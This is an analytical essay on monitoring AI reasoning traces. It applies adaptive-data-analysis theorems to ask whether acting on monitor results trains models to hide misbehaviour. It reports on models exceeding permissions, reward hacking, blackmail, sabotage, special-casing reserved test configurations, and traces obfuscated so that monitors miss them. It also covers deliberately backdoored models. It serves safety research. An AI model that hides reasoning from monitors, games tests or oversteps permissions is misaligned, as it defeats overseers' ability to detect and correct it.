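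According to the same report, Anthropic does not train directly against its monitors, but it does act on what they find, so their results "inform our training process indirectly". If a model refuses too many harmless requests, Anthropic adds training data that demonstrates the right behaviour. If Anthropic finds a reward hack, it fixes the environment or the reward. For subtler problems such as blackmail, it looks for the root cause, which took several months in that case and led to training data very unlike the evaluation. It has deliberately left some behaviours alone, including whistleblowing, because it has not done enough work on their causes.

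After Mythos Preview took actions such as exceeding its permissions during early internal use, Anthropic added training environments that penalise such actions. It did not check progress against any evaluation while building them. The environments reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for completing the task, so the model gains nothing by doing the same thing more covertly. Both choices are attempts to make training more likely to remove the behaviour and less likely to teach the model to hide it.

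Anthropic likens its process to the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets, with monitoring and audits as the test set. When these reveal a problem, the company builds a simple evaluation that reproduces it and uses that evaluation to compare fixes, which rely on data from a third source. This separation is useful, but the comparison somewhat overstates it, since the results of a true test set would not prompt another round of fixes. Anthropic warns that frequent iteration against evaluations, using "interventions with many degrees of freedom", could have a similar effect to training on them, though it judged this risk to be low for Mythos Preview.

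Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more worried in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's later report from August. Mowshowitz argues that developers who know what they will measure are likely to manage it, and that using monitoring results as anything but an emergency alarm will optimise for obfuscation, though some of this is unavoidable. That seems too strong as a claim about the net effect. Each round favours whatever the monitor misses, but a developer whose repairs mostly fix the underlying problems will still end up with better models.

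### Which tests to train on

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that method, because they rely on that technique to detect misbehaviour. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further and objects even to training on judgements of outputs, since this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

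In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda questions whether there is a principled line here. All training optimises some proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda thinks it is an empirical question which proxies remain useful when optimised. Training generally finds the easiest route to a reward, so a monitor has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well at a task. When there is also an honest way to do well, the monitor only has to make cheating the harder route.

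A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Nanda worries more about training against a probe that is regularly retrained than about training against a fixed one. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably train a new one and use it to check the model. If the developer instead retrains the probe every 100 steps, the model may end up with activations that no probe can read easily. Nanda presents these as intuitions that still need testing.

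*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some of the available tests in training and withholding others for evaluation. Once a developer has trained on a test, it should expect a good score even from a misaligned model. If the withheld tests catch most of what the training tests miss, the developer can still notice a problem before release and try again. A monitor that misses the same traces as the one used in training is of little use for evaluation, even if nobody has trained on it. A commenter on the essay proposed measuring this overlap by training against one of several ways of detecting misalignment and seeing how much worse the others become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

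The essay also favours some ways of training on a test over others. A developer could have an AI judge describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, derive a principle from the descriptions, and teach the model that principle, instead of penalising each attempt that a monitor flags. The principle is meant to also cover versions of the misbehaviour that the monitor would miss. The essay recommends this more strongly for reward hacking and careless work than for scheming, where it says developers should probably just not deploy the model.

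More controversially, the essay suggests that if the tests are diverse enough, developers might safely train on all of them. Commenters objected that developers would need a withheld test to know whether this had worked, and one thought the reasoning trace was the best candidate. The essay's reply is that withheld tests are valuable but perhaps less essential than in ordinary machine learning. It draws an analogy to parents, who rarely avoid teaching a child good behaviour just to keep a fair test of the child's character. The reply admits that the analogy is imperfect, and the odds formula supports the commenters' objection. If developers train on every test, they would see good scores on all of them whether the models had become aligned or the tests had stopped working.

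Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, worried that developers will assume a useful technique is harmless until someone proves that it causes concealment. Outsiders can better judge whether it does if they know which tests a developer kept out of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some of this information. An update six days after publication clarified which alignment evaluations the company had constructed after training. Training could not have targeted those evaluations directly, though it could have targeted similar ones.

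## What adaptive data analysis proves about repeated looks at data

MacDermott's reassurance about validation data rests on experience. Since 2014, computer scientists in the field of adaptive data analysis have also been proving theorems that set worst-case limits on the errors an analyst can make by querying the same data repeatedly. The field covers datasets of any kind, from medical records to the test sets of machine learning competitions.

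### Queries, samples and populations

In the standard model, an analyst wants to learn about an unknown population, such as all patients with some disease. A mechanism, usually a computer program, holds a sample of n records drawn independently from the population, and the analyst can learn about the sample only by querying the mechanism.

A query is a function that gives every record a value between 0 and 1. To find out how common smoking is, for example, the analyst gives smokers a 1 and everyone else a 0. The right answer to a query is its average value over the population, and the natural estimate is its average value over the sample.

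The analyst asks k queries one at a time and may base each one on the answers so far, which form the feedback record. The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, every answer is within a tolerance α of the population average. An answer that fits the sample but not the population is overfitted. Smith (2017) notes in the survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this definition assumes nothing about how the analyst picks queries, except that the analyst sees only the answers, not the data.

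If the analyst writes down all k queries before anyone draws the sample, sample averages work very well. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one average is off by more than α is at most 2e^(−2nα²). Adding this up over k queries, the probability that any average is off by more than α is at most 2k·e^(−2nα²). With 10,000 records and 1,000 queries, the chance that any answer is off by more than 3 percentage points is at most about 3 in 100,000. Since k only multiplies a quantity that shrinks exponentially with n, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of k.

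### A majority vote among random guessers

Adaptive queries can break this guarantee even when the analyst has no bad intent. Suppose a sample contains 10,000 records, each labeled by a fair coin toss, so no rule can predict the labels of new records more than half the time. An analyst has 1,000 guessers that guess every label at random. The analyst asks how accurate each guesser is on the sample, reverses all the guesses of any that scored below 50%, and combines the 1,000 guessers by majority vote. In the last query, the analyst asks how accurate the vote is. The sample average is about 60%, but the vote is right only 50% of the time on new records.

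The figure takes four steps to derive.

1. A guesser's accuracy on 10,000 coin tosses averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/10,000), or 0.5 percentage points.
2. Reversing the poor guessers turns each shortfall into an equal surplus. A normally distributed quantity is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, so the guessers now average 50.4%.
3. On any one record in the sample, the number of correct votes therefore averages 504 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or about 15.8.
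4. The vote is right if more than 500 guessers are. That threshold is 4/15.8, or about 0.25, standard deviations below the average, and a normally distributed count exceeds it about 60% of the time.

With k guessers and n records, the same steps give an apparent accuracy of Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On 10,000 records, that is 51% for 10 guessers, 53% for 100 and 79% for 10,000.

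The first 1,000 answers were all fairly accurate, usually within 2 points of 50%. The last was off by 10 points because the analyst combined all their small errors. Each reversal tilted the vote slightly towards the labels that happened to be in the sample, and 1,000 small tilts in the same direction added up. If the analyst had decided which guessers to reverse before seeing any scores, an error of even 3 points would have been very unlikely.

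Combining weak predictors by a vote is a respectable technique, and Smith describes a version in which the analyst drops the predictors that perform poorly instead of reversing them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe a similar trap, Freedman's paradox, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. An analyst fits an equation to many variables, drops the ones that look insignificant, and fits it again to the rest. The second fit tends to show significant relationships even if none exist.

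A hostile analyst can do much worse with only two queries if the mechanism gives exact answers. In Smith's example, the analyst designs the first query so that the low-order digits of its answer encode every record in the sample. The second query assigns 1 to those records and 0 to all others. Its average is 1 on the sample and close to 0 in a large, varied population.

### Short feedback records

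Rounding the answers stops the two-query attack because a few digits can't hold a whole sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a general bound based on the same idea. Suppose that any analysis fixed in advance has at most a probability β of a bad outcome, such as an answer that is off by more than 3 points. If the analyst instead chooses the analysis after seeing a feedback record of b bits, the probability of a bad outcome is at most

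2^b × β

The proof counts the possible analyses. A record of b bits can take at most 2^b forms, and each form leads to one particular analysis. We could list all of these analyses before drawing the sample, and each has a probability of at most β of going wrong on that sample. The analyst's choice can go wrong only if at least one analysis on the list does, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 2^b · β.

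If β is one in a billion, a record of 10 bits raises the probability to at most about one in a million, and 20 bits to at most about one in a thousand. At 30 bits the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. More data can make up for a longer record, since β shrinks exponentially with n. At a tolerance of 3 percentage points, offsetting each extra bit takes about 385 more independent data points (ln 2 divided by 2α²).

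In the coin-toss example, the analyst's choice of vote depends on 1,000 bits, one for whether each guesser scored above or below half. With 10,000 records, the bound rules out errors larger than about 19 points. The actual error was 10 points, a little over half the bound.

The length of a record depends on how many different records the analyst might have received, which can be far fewer than the number of queries suggests. The answers to 1,000 pass-or-fail checks could take up 1,000 bits. But if the mechanism stops after the tenth failure, the record has at most ten failures. There are only about 2^78 ways to place at most ten failures among 1,000 answers, so 78 bits are enough to describe any such record.

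The counting argument holds however the records were generated, even if they aren't independent, and however cleverly the analyst uses the answers. Its weakness is that it treats every bit as equally dangerous, including bits that have little to do with the noise in the sample.

### Noisy answers and differential privacy

A second kind of guarantee comes from differential privacy, which allows answers of any length but makes them depend very little on any one record. Researchers devised it to protect people whose details are in statistical databases. A randomised mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing a single record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is roughly 1 + ε when ε is small. A looser version allows the probability to rise by a further small amount, δ.

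Adding noise to sample averages is the simplest way to achieve this. In a sample of 10,000, changing one record can move an average by at most 0.01 percentage points. If the mechanism adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1 percentage point, a single answer is 0.01-differentially private. The analyst still gets a useful estimate, and no single record has much effect on it.

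This also protects against overfitting. Suppose a private mechanism's answers lead the analyst to a new query. If one record in the sample had been replaced with a fresh one from the population before the analysis began, then by the definition of privacy the analyst would have arrived at any particular query with almost the same probability. The removed record would have had no influence on that analysis, so the query would fit it no better, on average, than any other member of the population. The new query can therefore fit records in the sample only very slightly better than records outside it. On average, the gap between the sample and the population is at most about ε, or 1 percentage point in the example.

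The swap bounds the error averaged over many repetitions of the analysis, but occasional errors might still be large. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) rules out frequent large errors with a thought experiment in which a larger program runs many copies of the analysis on separate samples and picks the query with the largest error. If each copy had more than a tiny chance of a large error, the program would probably find one. But the program uses only the outputs of private mechanisms, so it is private too, and a version of the swapping argument shows that it can't usually find a large error. The resulting theorem is that if a mechanism is private enough and its answers are close to the sample averages, those answers are also close to the population averages.

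Two properties of differential privacy make this work for adaptive queries. Nothing an analyst does with a private answer can make it less private, and privacy weakens gradually and predictably over a sequence of queries. As Smith explains, k steps that are each ε-private are together about ε√k-private, if we allow a small δ. The privacy loss grows more slowly than k because a record's small influences on different answers partly cancel, much as a random walk of k steps usually ends only about √k steps from its start.

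### Max-information

Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information to cover both short answers and private answers with one measure. Neither property implies the other, because a one-bit answer can reveal a particular person's record exactly and a private answer can run to any number of digits.

The max-information between a sample and a feedback record is at most m bits if no record makes any sample more than 2^m times as probable as it was before. An approximate version ignores a set of cases with a total probability of at most β′. The guarantee then has the same form as the one for short records:

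P(bad outcome) ≤ 2^m × P(bad outcome if the record came from a separate sample) + β′

By definition, each combination of a sample and a record is at most 2^m times as probable as it would be if the two were independent. The same bound therefore applies to the total probability of the bad combinations, apart from the cases set aside.

A record of b bits has approximate max-information of at most b + log₂(1/β′). A record can make a sample more than 2^b/β′ times as probable only if the record's own probability is below β′/2^b. There are at most 2^b possible records, so the total probability of these improbable records is below β′.

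Changing one record in a sample multiplies the probability of any outcome of an ε-differentially private mechanism by at most e^ε, so changing all n records multiplies it by at most e^(εn). With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 records, this limits max-information to 144 bits, which is a very weak guarantee. If the records are independent, their influences mostly cancel, and the limit falls to under 5 bits once we set aside cases with a total probability of one in a million. This proof applies only to the strict form of differential privacy, where δ = 0.

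Max-information adds up across steps, so an analyst who receives some private answers and some short ones can add the bits for each and apply a single bound to the total.

Mutual information, the kind of average that defines leakage, can't replace max-information here because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out rare but severe failures. A mechanism might reveal nothing nearly every time and occasionally reveal the entire sample, and the average would still be small. If an analysis fixed in advance fails once in a billion times, a one-bit record can at most double that rate, but a record that shares one bit of mutual information with the sample could raise it to about one in 60.

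### How much choosing a result can exaggerate it

Mutual information is enough to bound the average error. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who could report any of a large number of estimates and chooses one after looking at the data. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the estimates, with true values μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and let T be the number of the estimate that the analyst reports. The selection bias is the average difference between the reported estimate and its true value, and

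|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I)

Here σ measures how much each estimate varies from sample to sample. σ is at most 1/(2√n) for the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

The proof finds the minimum information needed to produce a given bias. If an estimate varies in a roughly bell-shaped way, any fact that shifts its average by Δ must carry at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats of information about it. The analyst's choice of a particular estimate is such a fact, and it usually suggests that the estimate came out high. The choice carries only I nats on average, so the average of Δ² is at most 2σ²I. Taking the square root gives the bound.

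If the analyst decides what to report before seeing the data, I is zero and there is no bias. In the coin-toss example, σ is 0.5 percentage points. For an analyst who picked the best of the 1,000 guessers, I would be ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the bound on the bias would be 1.9 points. The actual bias would be about 1.6. The analyst who reverses guessers and takes a vote asks only one more query, but chooses among 2^1,000 possible votes. I can then be up to 693 nats, and the bound is about 19 points, the same as from counting bits. The number of queries is a poor guide to the danger, because the vote's bias is six times as large as that from picking the best guesser, and the difference comes from making more use of the answers.

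This bound can be much lower than one based only on how many options the analyst had. In a simulation by Russo and Zou, one of 1,000 estimates reflected a real effect, and the analyst reported the largest. As the effect grew, the analyst's choice became more predictable, so it depended less on noise and the bias fell. In another example, an analyst keeps whichever measurement varies most and reports its average. With normally distributed data, a sample's variance is independent of the error in its average, so the choice causes no bias, however closely the analyst studied the variances.

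The bound can also be too pessimistic. An analyst could use the noise in one estimate to choose among others unrelated to it, which would use a lot of information but cause no bias. To calculate I, one must also know how the analyst would have chosen on samples that nobody drew. This is usually impossible to know when a person explores data freely, so limiting the information in the answers is safer. Russo and Zou show that the information from successive answers adds up, so a mechanism can set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering when the analyst reaches it.

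### How much data adaptive queries need

The safest way to answer adaptive queries is to use fresh data for each one. An answer accurate to within α takes roughly 1/α² records, so k answers take about k/α². Answering each query with its plain average over a single sample of n records is no better in general, because the error in examples like the majority vote grows as √(k/n).

Bassily and colleagues proved that with suitable noise, about √k/α² records are enough. The budget argument explains the square root, at least for normally distributed estimates. Suppose the mechanism adds noise with √k times the variance of the estimates. Each answer then reveals at most 1/(2√k) nats, so k answers reveal at most √k/2. By the Russo–Zou bound, the selection bias is at most σ√(2 × √k/2), or σ times the fourth root of k. The noise has a standard deviation of the same size. Less noise would allow more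 bias, while more noise would make the answers less accurate. Since σ shrinks as 1/√n, keeping the total error below α requires a sample size proportional to √k/α².

The table shows how the amount of data needed grows with the number of queries for a fixed tolerance. It leaves out constants, so the numbers are best compared within a column.

| Queries (k) | All fixed in advance (ln k) | Adaptive, with noise (√k) | Adaptive, fresh data each time (k) |
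|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The omitted constants can matter a lot in practice, and so can the pattern of the queries. The majority vote uses 1,001 queries but only two rounds, because the first 1,000 don't depend on one another. A mechanism could answer both rounds reliably by using half of the sample for the scores and the other half for the vote. In general, if the queries fall into r rounds, splitting the data this way takes about r·log k/α² records.

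*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods in experiments. Splitting the data gave the smallest error in an analysis with 400 queries in the first round and one in the second. In an analysis with 400 successive rounds, adding noise reduced the error. The paper also presents a tool that examines an analysis's code and calculates an upper limit on its number of rounds, so that an analyst can choose a method before using the data. The tool needs the whole analysis written as a program, so it doesn't work for an analyst who makes up questions along the way.

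More elaborate mechanisms, such as Thresholdout and the Ladder, save data by giving the analyst less information when there is nothing new to report.

### The limit near n² queries

If the sample has to grow with √k, then a sample of n records can support about n² adaptive queries. Ignoring constants, 10,000 records would support 100 million queries. Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved that no efficient mechanism can do much better than this on every possible population. An efficient mechanism is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

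Their proofs construct an analyst who defeats the mechanism. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) summarise the method in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*. The analyst creates a population in which every record has its own secret key. In each query, the analyst encrypts the value for each record with that record's key. The mechanism holds the keys only for the records in its sample, so it can read only the values for those records. It therefore has to base its answers on the sample alone, and after enough answers the analyst can work out which records the sample contains. The analyst then asks a query that assigns 1 to those records and 0 to all others, as in the two-query attack.

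The attack needs encryption that an efficient mechanism can't break, so the result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. If there were no one-way functions, efficient mechanisms might answer well over n² queries. Smith notes that the limit holds without any such assumption if the length of the records can grow exponentially with the size of the sample, but real records aren't that long.

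A mechanism with unlimited computing time can do far better on records of ordinary size. It can keep a model of the whole population, with an estimated frequency for every possible record, and correct the model when it makes a mistake. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of k times the square root of the record length. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved that this is nearly the best possible for mechanisms whose answers fit both the sample and the population. But the running time grows with the number of possible records, which is about 10^30 for records of only 100 bits.

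*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, February 2026) avoids this limitation for some populations, with an efficient mechanism whose data requirement grows only with the logarithm of k. The mechanism starts from a rough approximation of the population, a known distribution that does not drastically understate how common any record is. Data with known features and unknown yes-or-no labels qualify, because guessing the labels at random understates the frequency of any real record by at most a factor of two.

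The proof reuses the bound for short records. The mechanism keeps a summary of the data and changes it only when an answer would otherwise be too far off. It never needs more than a limited number of changes, and a short list of them, together with the random choices made along the way, determines every query and answer. The analyst has therefore seen only a short record, no matter how many queries there were. However, the amount of data needed grows with 1/α⁴ instead of 1/α². At a tolerance of 3 percentage points, 1/α⁴ is about 1.2 million, compared with 1,100 for 1/α², so the method saves data only when the number of queries is very large.

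For populations in general, the square-root bound remains the standard. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes it as essentially tight and instead examines whether someone could check the results of an adaptive analysis with less data than it took to produce them.

### Honest and hostile analysts

The positive results hold for every analyst because their proofs don't depend on the analyst's motives, so a careful scientist and a saboteur who ask the same queries get answers with the same guarantee. The majority vote example shows that good intentions don't prevent overfitting.

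The negative results, by contrast, show only that some analyst can defeat the mechanism on some population. The attack near n² queries relies on secret keys hidden in the data, and no ordinary scientist would ask encrypted questions. Cohen and colleagues cite later work that finds a limit of about n² even when one party chooses the population and another, who knows no secrets about it, asks the queries. That makes the attack less artificial, but the second party is still trying to make the mechanism fail. Russo and Zou place most real analysts between such an adversary and one who follows classical statistics, since they explore more freely than classical statistics allows but want to find true results. Such an analyst may get reliable answers to many more queries than the guarantees cover, although no theorem proves this.

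In mid-2026, Cohen and colleagues also proved that the noise has to be truly unpredictable if the analyst has unlimited computing power. Against such an analyst, any mechanism that makes no random choices can be off by more than 10 percentage points after only about n·log n queries. The analyst lists every sample that would have produced the answers so far, and looks for a query on which those samples would lead to different answers. Each reply eliminates a fixed fraction of the list, until only the true sample is left. If the mechanism has a limited supply of random bits, each bit lets it last about one more query. The first version of the paper covered only special cases, and the researchers obtained the general proof with the help of ChatGPT. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a mechanism can answer about n² queries without true randomness, again under a cryptographic assumption.

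Most of these results also require independent records. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) examines correlated data, which can make even a single query impossible to answer. For example, a source might be equally likely to produce a sample of all zeros, all ½s or all ones, and a single sample would not reveal the other possibilities. To exclude such cases, the paper considers only queries that a sample average would answer accurately if the analyst had fixed them in advance. Even with this restriction, mechanisms that add noise to sample averages can answer only about n adaptive queries from a sample of n records, compared with about n² when the records are independent. For a sample of 10,000 records, that is about 10,000 queries instead of 100 million.

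In this construction, each sample consists of a few distinct data points repeated many times, so an analyst who identifies those few has identified the whole sample. The bound for short feedback records still applies. But β, the probability that even an analysis fixed in advance goes wrong, can be much larger when the data points are correlated, and each bit of feedback may then double an already high probability.

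## Whether those guarantees cover reasoning traces

A developer that reads traces and then changes how it trains models is in a similar position to the analyst in these theorems. The obvious mapping treats each trace as a record, every trace the model would write across its tasks as the population, and a question such as "what share of traces did the monitor flag?" as a query. The theorems would then limit the gap between the flagged share in a sample and the flagged share in the population, no matter how the developer chose its queries.

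Applying the guarantees to reasoning traces depends on three premises: the population stays fixed, the records are independent, and the analyst learns about the data only through controlled answers. AI development makes all three harder to satisfy, though choosing different records can partly restore the first two. Even if all three hold, a flag rate may not measure what the team cares about, and traces may change for reasons unrelated to anyone's queries.

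### Each new model writes different traces

In Dwork and colleagues' setting, the analyst works on one fixed dataset. A team that trains a new model after reading a report changes the population, because the new model produces different traces. An accurate flag rate for March's model may therefore describe a model the team no longer uses.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) trains models to pass standard safety tests and then give harmful answers after a single update on harmless data. The paper builds in this flaw deliberately, so it is evidence that such models are possible, but not that they are common.

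The team can restore a fixed population by treating scenarios as the records. A scenario is a task with its files and tools, plus a way to tell whether a model misbehaved. The developer draws a set of scenarios once. Testing each new model is then a new query on that set, which returns the share of scenarios where the model misbehaves without being caught. Machine learning test sets already work this way, with different models answering the same questions.

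*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) uses the same translation for a system in which AI models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics processors. The records are test configurations, such as input size, and each candidate program is a query. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to applying the theory to AI development, although it concerns the speed of programs, not reasoning traces.

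The repair works only while the scenarios resemble what the models do. Scenarios built for a model that edits single files are a poor guide to how a later model will behave when it runs experiments for days.

### Traces that resemble one another

A single model's traces can be independent records even though they all come from the same weights, provided the developer draws scenarios independently and runs the model on each one separately, with no shared memory. The weights are then part of what defines the population.

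Repetition among the scenarios is a bigger problem. Developers often make many tasks from one template and run each task many times, so 10,000 attempts at 150 tasks are closer to 150 independent records than to 10,000.

The guarantees can tolerate some dependence between records. Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022), in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, measure dependence with a number ψ, which is roughly how far knowing all the other records can shift the probabilities for one record. They prove that dependence adds at most 2ψ to the error of a differentially private mechanism. If ψ is 1 percentage point, the extra error is at most 2 points, and a sample of n records still supports about n² queries. They also construct a case where the error is about ψ, so no general bound can be much smaller.

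This guarantee breaks down when the set contains near-copies. If every scenario has one, each record can be almost determined from the others, so ψ can be close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The developer can remove the copies or count each family of related tasks as one record. The counting bound for short feedback records doesn't require independence, which makes it the most useful of the general results here, but using it still requires knowing how often an analysis fixed in advance would go wrong.

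### Reading that nobody counts

The guarantees work by controlling every answer the analyst receives, so the algorithm has to control the analyst's access to the data, as Dwork and colleagues state in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. AI companies don't control access to reasoning traces in this way. OpenAI uses trace monitoring to look for reward hacking and other misbehaviour in its frontier models and in the agents it runs internally. If an engineer spent an afternoon scrolling through transcripts, a log of formal queries would not include what they saw.

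A person can read 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, in an afternoon. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16.6 bits, so that much text could carry up to 1.7 million bits. Ordinary text is much more predictable and carries less, but even 0.3 bits per token would total 30,000 bits. With 10,000 independent records, Russo and Zou's bound reaches 100 percentage points, where it no longer excludes anything, at about 29,000 bits. If people can read freely, then, a bound based on what they have read isn't useful.

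Information also reaches models through documents that nobody thinks of as answers to queries. In three of Gallego's tasks, the written description happened to mention the configuration reserved for a final check, and some of the models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the mention and reran the search, the special code disappeared. In one case, the winning program ran the reserved configuration at 2.31 times the original speed with the mention and at 0.68 times without it.

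*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) avoids this problem by bounding generalization error using the information that the final choice carries about the data. That information can't exceed the entropy of the choice. If a team has to pick one of 16 training plans that it wrote in advance, its decision can carry at most 4 bits, even if the team reads every trace, because the number of plans sets the limit.

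This works only when people choose from a fixed list of options. Twenty successive choices among 16 options carry up to 80 bits. But an engineer who reads a trace and then writes 50 lines of code for a new environment is choosing among an enormous number of possible programs. Most of the detail in that code is probably unrelated to the trace, but nobody knows how much is related.

### Flags and misbehaviour

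Suppose all three premises hold. The team then has an accurate flag rate, which may not be what it wanted to know.

If a model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches half of them, it flags 5% of runs (ignoring false alarms). If the flag rate later falls to 1%, the model may now be cheating in 2% of runs while the monitor still catches half, or it may be cheating as often as before while the monitor catches one case in ten. Running the monitor on another million traces would give a more precise estimate of the flag rate but would not show which explanation is right.

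Duzan and Stickland (2026) measured something very like the second possibility in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They asked seven reasoning models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark, such as that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. The remark changed the model's choice in 43% of runs. A monitor that was told which remark to look for detected its influence in only 16% of those runs.

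They then added an instruction that a developer might write to reduce bias, telling the model to focus on practical factors such as price and timing. The remark still changed the choice in 42% of runs, but detection fell to 5%. A developer looking only at the flags would have concluded that the instruction had removed most of the bias. The monitor had only summaries of the traces for the three Claude models, but detection also fell for the four models whose full traces were available.

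Labels solve this problem where the developer can get them. If the developer knows from other evidence which runs involved misbehaviour, they can measure what share of those runs the monitor missed. Duzan and Stickland could do this because they had planted the remarks themselves and knew what each model chose without them. Hidden tests can provide labels for some kinds of reward hacking.

Runs are hardest to label when the label depends on intent. Suppose a coding agent leaves a security hole in a program. If its trace describes the hole as deliberate, a person can confidently label the run as sabotage. Without that remark, the person couldn't rule out an honest mistake. So people often can't label the cases that would be most informative about a monitor's blind spot.

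Unlabelled data can establish a minimum for how much error two models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of AI models on opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. In the paper's tests, up to 37% of what two models agreed on was false, and contradictions alone could establish a minimum of 11%. The paper proves that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the verdicts alone, because a pair of models that confidently and consistently gets a question backwards looks the same as a pair that is right.

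*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, proves that reading the trace as well as the prompt can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the trace adds about the property being monitored. This bound limits how good a monitor can be for a given model, but not how much worse the monitor might become when people act on its reports.

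### Other causes of change

Traces can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone reading them. Besides direct grading and spillover, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists training documents that describe how monitoring works, which can lead a model to conceal things, and rewards for short traces, which can remove details a monitor would have used.

Korbak and colleagues raise a more general worry about training on outcomes. In earlier methods, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged, which favoured text that people could follow. Training on outcomes does not favour readable text, and its effect may grow as developers spend more computing power on it. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, traces became obfuscated even with no pressure on them, so a team could ration its queries perfectly and still lose the ability to monitor its model's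 reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the guarantee we want. A labelled test of the finished model would reveal the loss regardless of its cause. For a guarantee about the whole development process, we can include these causes in the risk of each training plan and count only the information that people take from traces.

### What developers reuse

In medicine and social science, researchers reuse data because a new sample can take years to collect. Reasoning traces are much faster to produce. A developer could have a model write 10,000 overnight and use a fresh batch for every question, which would eliminate overfitting to any particular batch.

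Scenarios are harder to replace, because someone has to build each one and check that it works. Once engineers have studied the scenarios in detail, later models may also do better on them than on similar tasks. Someone has to investigate each run to label it, and the label may not apply to the next model's run in the same scenario.

The monitor is the hardest to replace. The same monitor, or a close relative, reads every batch of traces, so each patch or rejected checkpoint can shift the surviving models slightly towards whatever the monitor misses. This blind spot has the same role as chance in the majority vote example, where a new sample of coin tosses would have exposed the error at once. A new batch of traces doesn't provide the same check, because it goes to a monitor with the same blind spot.

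The familiar results on sample size are therefore mostly irrelevant. With enough fresh traces, the team can answer any number of questions about flag rates, but it learns nothing about what flag rates don't measure.

### A bound on hidden failures

The counting argument applies to any kind of bad outcome, so it can still yield a result about the blind spot. Here, a hidden failure is a finished model with a serious fault that the monitor does not flag. A plan is a complete set of instructions for training, which may include rules for responding to test scores and outputs, but not to traces.

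Suppose every plan that the team might follow has at most a probability δ of ending in a hidden failure if the team commits to it in advance. If the team instead lets its choices depend on b bits of feedback from traces, then

P(hidden failure) ≤ 2^b × δ

As before, b bits of feedback can take at most 2^b forms, and each leads to one plan. This holds whether the bits arrive all at once or over a year.

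If δ is 0.1%, then 5 bits give a limit of 3.2% and 8 bits give 26%. At 10 bits the result exceeds 100%, so there is no bound. Choosing one of 32 checkpoints takes 5 bits, and a team could easily use 10 bits in a week.

A well-meaning team can come close to the bound, which looks pessimistic because it allows for feedback that steers the team towards failure every time. Suppose the team trains 32 models, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a hidden failure. The sound models make occasional small mistakes, which the monitor flags. A model with a hidden failure happens to draw no flags. If the team releases the model with the fewest flags, it will release one with a hidden failure whenever there is one among the 32, which is 3.15% of the time.

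The limit adds up the chance of a hidden failure in each plan that the feedback could lead to, so one bad plan can account for most of it. If 31 of the 32 plans have a 0.01% chance of a hidden failure and the other has a 20% chance, the limit is 20.3%. A plan that penalises suspicious phrases in traces might well be such a plan. What people may do in response to a trace can therefore matter more than how many bits they receive.

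The main weakness is that nobody knows δ. To show with 95% confidence that δ is below 0.1% for a single plan, a developer would have to train about 3,000 models under that plan and find no hidden failures. The developer would also need a way to find failures that its monitor doesn't flag. In MacDermott's example, 9% of randomly drawn models were misaligned and passed the test. If δ is 9%, 3 bits give a limit of 72%, and 4 bits give no limit at all.

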